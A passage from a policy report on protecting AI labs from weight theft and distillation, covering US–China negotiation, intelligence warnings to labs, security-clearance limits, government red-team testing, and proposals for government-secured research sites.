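A similar promise about AI would be harder to write. Model weights are useful for hacking and military planning as well as for business, so a government could steal them and say it was spying for national security. The promise would have to ban stealing weights for any purpose. The United States would presumably have to leave Chinese models alone in return, and American intelligence agencies might well object to that.

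Distillation is a better subject for negotiation. Beijing knows the six accused companies and regulates them closely, so it could probably stop most of their copying if it wanted to, whereas it has much less influence over an engineer in California who wants to start a company. However, the July talks in Chengdu produced no commitment to stop the copying.

### Security help for labs

Governments can also help labs protect themselves without first identifying a thief. In October 2024 President Biden made foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for intelligence collection, and told agencies to warn developers promptly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked agencies to work with developers on threats including hackers and insiders.

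Warnings from government are most useful against hostile intelligence services. A counter-intelligence agency may learn from an intercepted message that a fake recruiter is approaching chip designers, which a lab could not find out by itself. The agency is unlikely to hear about an engineer who is quietly copying files for his own start-up.

Secrecy rules make such warnings harder to deliver. An American company generally can't apply for a security clearance unless a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it, usually because the company needs secret information for a contract. Foreign citizens can't normally hold a full clearance, which excludes many AI researchers. A lab's security chief might therefore learn that a particular recruiter works for the MSS but be unable to tell the researchers the recruiter is contacting. Clearing more people would help a little. Agencies would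 help more by writing an unclassified version of each warning that gives the recruiter's name and methods but not the source of the information.

Government teams can also test a lab's defences. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That test covered only a product. To find out whether a spy could steal the weights, a team would have to try to break into the lab's network, trick its staff and approach its suppliers, as an intelligence service would. Former intelligence officers could do some of this privately, but serving ones know more about current foreign methods. A lab will be reluctant to invite government testers if a bad result might lead to a lawsuit or a fine, so the testers should be separate from any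 regulator.

The most ambitious proposals call for government-secured facilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had complained to OpenAI's board about the company's security, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the most advanced research should move into a government project at a secure site. The state could then supply guards, cleared staff and counter-intelligence officers that no company can hire. But officials would gain a great deal of power over the technology, and foreign researchers might have to leave. IFP's proposal for a national SL5 programme is more modest, because companies could choose whether to use what the programme develops.

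Even a closed government site needs controls on the people inside it. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, had official approval to work at Los Alamos, so the fence and guards did not stop him.
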